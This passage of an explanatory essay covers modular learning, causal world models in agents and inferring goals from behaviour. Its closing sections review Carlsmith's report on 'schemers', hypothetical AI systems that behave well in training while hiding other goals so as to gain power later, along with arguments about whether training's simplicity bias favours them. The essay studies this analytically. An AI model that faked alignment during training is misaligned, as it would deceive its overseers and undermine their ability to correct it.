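Finally, the parts must not interact in new ways. For example, one alloy might crack in only one of the presses. If any metal can interact with any press, the learner needs 25 numbers for the metal-press pairs and 4 more for assembly, or 29 in total. If all three stages can interact freely, it needs all 125 and gains nothing from dividing the problem. Whether the stages interact depends on the factory, so a modular learner can be confidently wrong about a combination it has never seen.

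### Do networks find the parts?

The same counting suggests that modular networks should need far less data when a task has many inputs. Suppose a task has six inputs, each with ten possible values. A table of every combination has a million entries. But if the answer is a sum of six contributions, each depending on one input, six tables of ten entries each are enough.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of this difference for neural networks. For a network without separate modules, the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the input varies. For a modular network, the number of examples doesn't depend on how many dimensions the input has, provided that the task is a sum of parts that each depend on a few dimensions and the modules match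 those parts. The theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is only an approximation for real networks, and it doesn't cover networks that choose which module to use for each input.

Building a network out of modules doesn't guarantee that the modules will match the task. In one experiment by Boopathy and colleagues, networks had to learn sums of sine waves that ran in different directions through the input space. Although the task was modular, modular networks with random starting weights needed more data than ordinary ones.

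Boopathy and colleagues solved much of this problem with a preference for simplicity. Before ordinary training, their method starts with a set of input directions for each module to respond to and calculates the smallest weights that would fit the data. It then adjusts the directions to make those weights smaller. They reasoned that fitting the data along the wrong directions would take larger weights, and on the sine waves the method found directions close to the true ones. Modular networks that started from these directions needed less data than modular networks that started from random ones, and less than ordinary networks.

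The method also worked on images made up of several small photographs, all of which the network had to classify at once. It predicted more accurately than the alternatives and could classify combinations of categories absent from the training data. But the amount of data it needed still grew with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the difficulty of training modular networks. They also adapted the method to the known form of each task, so the experiments don't show that it could discover an unfamiliar kind of structure.

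Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured directly how well modules match a task. In their simplest task, a network received two numbers and a label that told it which rule to apply, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the numbers. They gave the modular networks exactly one module per rule and compared four designs:

| Design | How it chooses modules |
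|---|---|
| Ordinary network | It has no separate modules |
| Modular | It learns to choose from the numbers and the label |
| Modular, label only | It learns to choose from the label alone |
| Perfectly specialised | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

Perfect specialisation improved performance greatly when there were many rules, but not much when there were few. Modular networks that had to learn which module to use did only slightly better than ordinary networks. Their modules often failed to specialise. In one example, one module was never active while another handled two rules. A lack of data can't explain these failures, because every training step used new examples. Mittal and colleagues conclude that such networks need further inductive biases.

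Much larger models also struggle with composition. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that even state-of-the-art language models can't reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers have tried adding training examples with recombined parts, designing special architectures and changing the training procedure. The paper argues that these approaches still train a model to predict individual tokens, rather than rewarding it for getting the whole combination right. These failures may not be permanent, since the cited evidence predates the newest models and *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites a study titled "Scaling can lead to compositional generalization".

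### Why compositional mappings can be easier to learn

Even a network without built-in modules may tend to learn mappings that treat parts separately. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that this tendency comes from how training a network on one example affects its predictions on others. The effect depends partly on how similarly the network processes the two examples and how far its current prediction is from the target.

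Suppose a network has to name a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, using each of the names AA, AB, BA and BB once. There are 24 ways to do this. Eight of them are compositional, with one letter for colour and the other for shape. In the other 16, one letter depends on the combination of colour and shape. For example, it might be A for the red circle and the blue square, and B for the other two.

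The compositional names could be easier to learn because the network treats objects that share one property as more similar than objects that share none. Suppose a training step that moves the output for one object by 1 also moves it by 0.4 for objects that share one property with it, and by 0.1 for the object that shares none. If a letter stands for colour, the red circle's own training step moves its output by 1 in the right direction, and the red square's adds 0.4. The blue circle's step moves it back by 0.4 and the blue square's by 0.1, so the total is 0.9. If the letter depends on the combination of colour and shape, the blue square's step adds 0.1, but the red square's and the blue circle's each subtract 0.4, leaving 0.3. The network therefore learns the colour letter three times as fast. A network that measured similarity differently might not have this advantage.

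Ren connects this to description length. Suppose someone gives each of the 125 production lines its own three-letter name from an alphabet of five letters. Specifying an arbitrary list of names takes about 695 bits, but specifying one in which each letter stands for one stage takes only about 23. Ren finds that networks learn simpler mappings faster, which fits the compression account. But compositional mappings also treat the stages separately, so we can't tell from this result whether compression or modularity is the better explanation.

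Repeated copying can strengthen the preference. In *self-distillation*, a new network learns from the outputs of an earlier network of the same design. *Iterated learning* repeats this over several generations, usually with limited training in each. In 2023, Ren, Samuel Lavoie and colleagues used iterated learning in a method for improving compositional generalisation.

The four objects show how small differences can build up. Suppose the colour and combination patterns are equally strong in the original outputs, and each generation stops when it has learned 90% of the colour pattern in its teacher's outputs. By then it has learned only 54% of the combination pattern. After five generations, 59% of the original colour pattern remains but only 4% of the combination pattern.

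Both patterns fade, however, so a chain of networks that only copied one another would eventually lose everything. The learner also needs training on the real task, which keeps it from settling on something too simple, such as the same name for all four objects. Iterated learning favours whatever networks learn quickly, so if a spurious feature is easier to learn than the causal one, copying will strengthen the wrong pattern.

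### What must an adaptable agent know?

The experiments don't show whether a learner could transfer its knowledge well without any causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a learner needs one to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes. In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The agent can be a person or a program, and the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent learned.

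The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk without treating them. It also assumes that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and that the agent does well under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent can know which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

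If the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions across all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects its payoff. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor gains a point for flagging a patient who has a disease, loses a point for flagging one who doesn't, and gets nothing for leaving a patient unflagged. The doctor should flag everyone if more than half of them are ill. Now suppose someone cures a random share of the patients first, and the doctor stops flagging when that share reaches 37.5%. At that point, the remaining 62.5% of the original cases make up half of all patients, so an observer can work out from the doctor's decisions alone that 80% were ill to begin with. Repeating the test after giving everyone clean water would show how water quality affects the disease.

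The theorem fails only for finely tuned probabilities, somewhat like the heater that exactly cancelled the weather. Slightly suboptimal decisions still determine an approximate model, although it may lack some of the weaker arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. They expected the result to extend to agents whose decisions do affect the environment, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

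Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully and get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The goals consist of up to n steps, and the agent must achieve each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its behaviour then determines the probability P of each possible result of each action, with an error of at most

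√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action works half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps, 7.5 points for 101 steps and 2.4 points for 1,001. The proof again uses choices, this time between goals that can't both be achieved. For example, an agent might have to choose between aiming for an action to succeed at most 40 times in 100 attempts and aiming for it to succeed more than 40 times. Its choice gives evidence about how likely the action is to succeed.

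Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to these agents. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem requires multi-step goals, because an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can act perfectly even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. For example, if two variables always change in the same time step, an agent that knows how they change together can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the direction of causation if someone may intervene on one of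 them.

### Is the agent's model simple or modular?

Neither theorem requires the model to be simple. If many causes affect the agent's payoff, a perfect agent has to know about all of them. An imperfect agent can manage with a simpler model, because the theorems allow it to miss weak causal links and rare events. For example, with δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the model's estimate of a 0.1% probability could be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. These omissions limit how well it can perform.

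The theorems also don't show that the agent stores its mechanisms separately. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could work out the causal model from the policy. Suppose an agent in the factory has memorised a good decision for each of the 125 production lines, and for a fine enough grid of mixtures and other interventions. An observer could extract a causal model with separate mechanisms from this table, but the table doesn't store those mechanisms separately. If a press changed in a way that the table didn't cover, the agent couldn't adapt by correcting a single entry.

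Engineers can build an agent with separate parts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes one that represents the environment as separate variables and treats each distribution shift as an intervention on a causal model. The agent tracks the probability of each state and the probability that each shift has occurred.

If nobody designed a learner to be modular, we have to look inside it to find out how it stores what it knows. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside the network. When they edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even if that position could not have occurred in the training data. This is evidence that the network stored the state of the board in a form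 that researchers could change separately, but not that it stored the rules of the game as separate mechanisms.

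## Can simplicity identify the goals of an agent?

Richens and Everitt's observer could work out how many patients were ill from the doctor's decisions, but only by knowing how many points the doctor gained or lost for each decision. People usually face the opposite problem, in which they can see someone's situation and actions and have to infer what the person wants. Many combinations of wants and ways of pursuing them fit the same behaviour, so a preference for simplicity might help to choose between them.

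### Why describe anything by its goals?

Suppose a town has 100 junctions with four possible directions at each, and we want to predict a woman's route to her favourite café from wherever she starts. A table with one direction for each junction takes 200 bits. Alternatively, we could give the café's junction, which takes 6.6 bits, and a rule for finding the shortest route on a street map. If the rule takes 500 bits and we already have the map, the table is shorter for one person. But the same rule works for everyone. For ten people with different destinations, the tables take 2,000 bits, while the rule and the ten destinations take 566. If the council closes a street, many of the tables will be wrong, but the rule and the destinations won't need to change.

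The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses how well this works for different systems. It works poorly for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The stance works very well for the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

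### Working backwards from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals by running a model of planning in reverse. By Bayes' theorem,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from assuming that agents usually, but not always, take efficient routes to their goals.

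In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated how likely each alien was to be heading for goal A, B or C. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. In a simplified version of the model, the probability of a route with n steps is proportional to e^(−βn), where a higher β means the alien chooses shorter routes more reliably. Suppose an alien goes round the wall when going through the gap would have saved two steps on the way to B but none on the way to A.

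| How the alien plans | Chance of going round if the goal is A | Chance of going round if the goal is B | What the detour suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliably (β = 1) | 50% | 12% | A, by 4.2 to 1 |
| Less reliably (β = 0.5) | 50% | 27% | A, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Prefers longer routes (β = −1) | 50% | 88% | B, by 1.8 to 1 |

The same detour can therefore be evidence for either goal, depending on how well the alien plans.

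Across 99 animations, a model that allowed the alien to change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. The fixed-goal model could explain an indirect path only as bad planning. But a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last move had a correlation of 0.96, because its predictions were similar to the better model's for most of the animations. When an alien had gone round the wall and its last move suited A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. This is the clearest evidence that people consider the alien's planning, because the rule of thumb couldn't explain it.

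### Agent or device?

Baker and colleagues told their participants that the aliens had goals, whereas Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system has a goal at all. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of description. The next move of a *device* depends on the square in front of it and its last move. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The researchers calculated a marginal likelihood for each kind of description, averaging over possible reactions for devices and over goals and error rates for agents.

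When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path took about 16 bits to encode as the behaviour of an agent and 26 as that of a device. If the two were equally likely beforehand, this difference makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. When the triangle ran in circles, the comparison strongly favoured the device.

However, the length of the agent description doesn't include the bits needed to specify how to calculate shortest routes. In the town example, the rule for finding routes took 500 bits, and adding anywhere near that many would reverse the result for a single short path. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, and describe the probability as subjective.

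All their agents also want to reach a balloon and usually take good steps towards it. The comparison doesn't include an agent that hates the magenta balloon and always fails to avoid it, although such an agent would take the same path.

### Someone who always turns left

Suppose a man turns left at every junction. At least three descriptions fit.

| How he chooses | What he prefers | If you want to please him, drive |
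|---|---|---|
| He picks the option he likes most | He likes left | Left |
| He always picks the option he likes least | He dislikes left | Right |
| He turns left whatever he prefers | He has no preferences | Either way |

All three predict a left turn at every junction, so watching him turn will never change their relative odds. They are also about equally long, because each includes turning left and a few words about how he chooses. The difference between them matters only to someone who wants to help him.

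Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. A *policy*, π, is what a person would do in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number that measures how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

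Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible, because some planner ignores its reward function and always produces π. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that three odd pairs are always close to the simplest:

- The planner produces π regardless, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
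- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

This is because the three odd pairs can all be built from the shortest program for any pair that fits. Applying that program's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the odd pairs. If those instructions take at most c bits, each odd pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, any pair (p, R) has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the reward function is −R and the planner reverses the sign of every reward before applying p. The razor therefore can't separate what someone wants from the exact opposite by more than a few bits.

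c depends on the programming language, as in other results about description length. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the first odd pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

### Might the razor be enough after all?

The theorem shows that the odd pairs are near the minimum length, but not that they are shorter than the pair most people would consider sensible. Even a small difference could matter, because under a prior like Solomonoff's, a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. To conclude that the razor leads to a bad choice, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the odd ones, which they argue informally but don't prove.

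One argument is that a sensible pair has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A second is that judgments about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person, so a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy. A third is that people have long looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour without finding one.

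Critics have replied that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is long. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the pair's length matters only if something shorter produces the same behaviour. Each odd pair contains a full description of the policy, and the shortest such description may be the person's real planning applied to their real preferences. In the town, the shortest way to record ten people's routes was to list their destinations and add a rule. A description in which those people want nothing would need the same list and rule, plus a few bits to specify that the destinations aren't wants.

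The critics add that the argument would also count against using the razor in physics. Instead of finding laws and initial conditions, someone could posit an empty universe and a single law consisting of the shortest program that lists every event. Few people conclude that the razor is useless in physics. But physicists can vary the initial conditions and see whether a supposed law still holds. No further observation of behaviour can test supposed preferences in this way, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

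The critics are right that the case against the razor is incomplete. But their defence also assumes that one part of the brain stores preferences and another acts on them, and that the shortest program for human behaviour is divided in the same place. That program might not have two such parts. Even if it does, the problem of opposites remains. A programmer can write the same route finder to maximise a reward or minimise a penalty, and it works equally well whether we take the number to measure what someone wants or what they want to avoid.

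### What breaks the tie?

In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. One candidate is that people seek rewards and avoid costs, given their beliefs. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that psychologists have long considered this a key principle of how we understand one another, and that children use it by the age of five to attribute beliefs and desires. It is less clear how the principle first develops.

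Different assumptions rule out different descriptions of the man who turns left. If everyone plans in the same way and people differ only in what they want, then he can't be turning left regardless of what he wants, because other people turn right. If people usually get what they want when it is easy, then he doesn't dislike going left. The second assumption is the important one because only it distinguishes a preference from its opposite.

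The second assumption is hard to support with facts about behaviour. Natural selection doesn't help, because an animal that hated food but always failed to avoid it would eat as much as one that loved it. Each of us has one case, our own, in which we seem to know both what we want and what we do. Extending this to other people is reasonable because they resemble us, but that argument relies on similarity rather than simplicity, and it gets weaker for systems less like us.

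Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She stays in, either because she wants his money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has concluded from his confident play that he will. In the first case she works out her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour. An observer who could read the program in her head could tell which explanation was right, provided they knew which variables stood for the cards and which for Bob.

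### Would training favour simple goals?

The same problem arises with AI systems. A system might behave well in training because it has the goal its designers intended, or because it has a different goal and is behaving well to gain power later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second kind of system a *schemer* and asks whether a simplicity bias in training would make schemers more likely.

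The argument that a preference for simplicity would favor schemers comes mainly from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so training could pick whichever of them is simplest. A system that is meant to be helpful and honest has to have one particular goal, which might be complicated. If the two systems are otherwise the same, the schemer will be simpler overall.

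Carlsmith thinks discussions of this topic are often vague about what "simple" means. He considers the length of a program that would do the same thing as the network, and the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to do it. He finds the second more useful because using fewer parameters for one purpose leaves more for improving performance elsewhere.

He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the network. But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, because it has to know what its trainers want to seem to provide it. This fits the theorems showing that agents that do well at enough different tasks must contain a model of their world. The schemer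 can therefore save parameters only on whatever makes one concept rather than another its goal.

In a simple picture, the network stores its concepts in a list, and its goal is a pointer to one of them. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a thousand trillion), a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but the difference may be very small.

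Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 is negligible. But if training weighted networks the way Solomonoff's prior weights programs, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about a thousand trillion times as probable. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume this. Nobody knows how well a list of pointers describes a real network, and he advises against relying on that description.

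He has other doubts about the argument:

- A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop, which may take more parameters than a simpler goal saves.
- If training favoured simple goals strongly enough, it might produce a system that wants to maximise something unrelated to its training, such as the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith finds this implausible. Perhaps networks find it easier to adopt goals that were prominent in training, but that would help the intended goal as well.
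- A simplicity bias may help a network predict the world because the patterns in the world are often simple. This gives no similar reason for a network to have simple goals, because there is usually no correct goal for it to discover.

### Can we count the possible goals?

A related argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Carlsmith warns against confusing this argument, which is about the number of goals, with the one about simplicity. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more suspects, but that doesn't make any of the suspects simple. In the same way, there could be many possible schemers even if each of them were complicated.

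Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that this kind of counting would also prove that neural networks can't generalise, since most of the functions that fit a network's training data are useless for new cases. Networks often generalise anyway, because training doesn't choose among those functions with equal probability.

This is a good objection to any argument that only counts goals, but it doesn't show that training favours honest goals. Networks avoid bad generalisation partly because they are biased towards simple functions, and Hubinger argues that such a bias would favour schemers. To settle this, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each kind of goal.

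Recent experiments bear on this only indirectly. The results of Mingard and colleagues (2025) and Pakman and colleagues (2026) support Belrose and Pope's point that simply counting functions is misleading, because random weights produce some functions more often than others. But the networks in these experiments only labelled short strings or small images, so they had no goals to compare.

Marty and colleagues' 2026 theory bears more directly on this question, because it treats a network as a compressor that adopts a longer rule only once the rule saves enough bits to offset its extra length. If a schemer behaves exactly like an honest system throughout training, the honest goal never saves any bits, and the compressor keeps whichever goal is shorter, however much data there is. But if pretending leads to occasional mistakes that add an average of a thousandth of a bit per example, an honest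 goal that takes 50 more bits to describe would offset its extra length after 50,000 examples.

Applying the theory to goals in this way assumes that a large network stores its goal separately from the rest of what it knows, and that the length of a goal affects training in the same way as the length of any other rule. Marty and colleagues tested neither assumption, since their networks were small and only classified digits.
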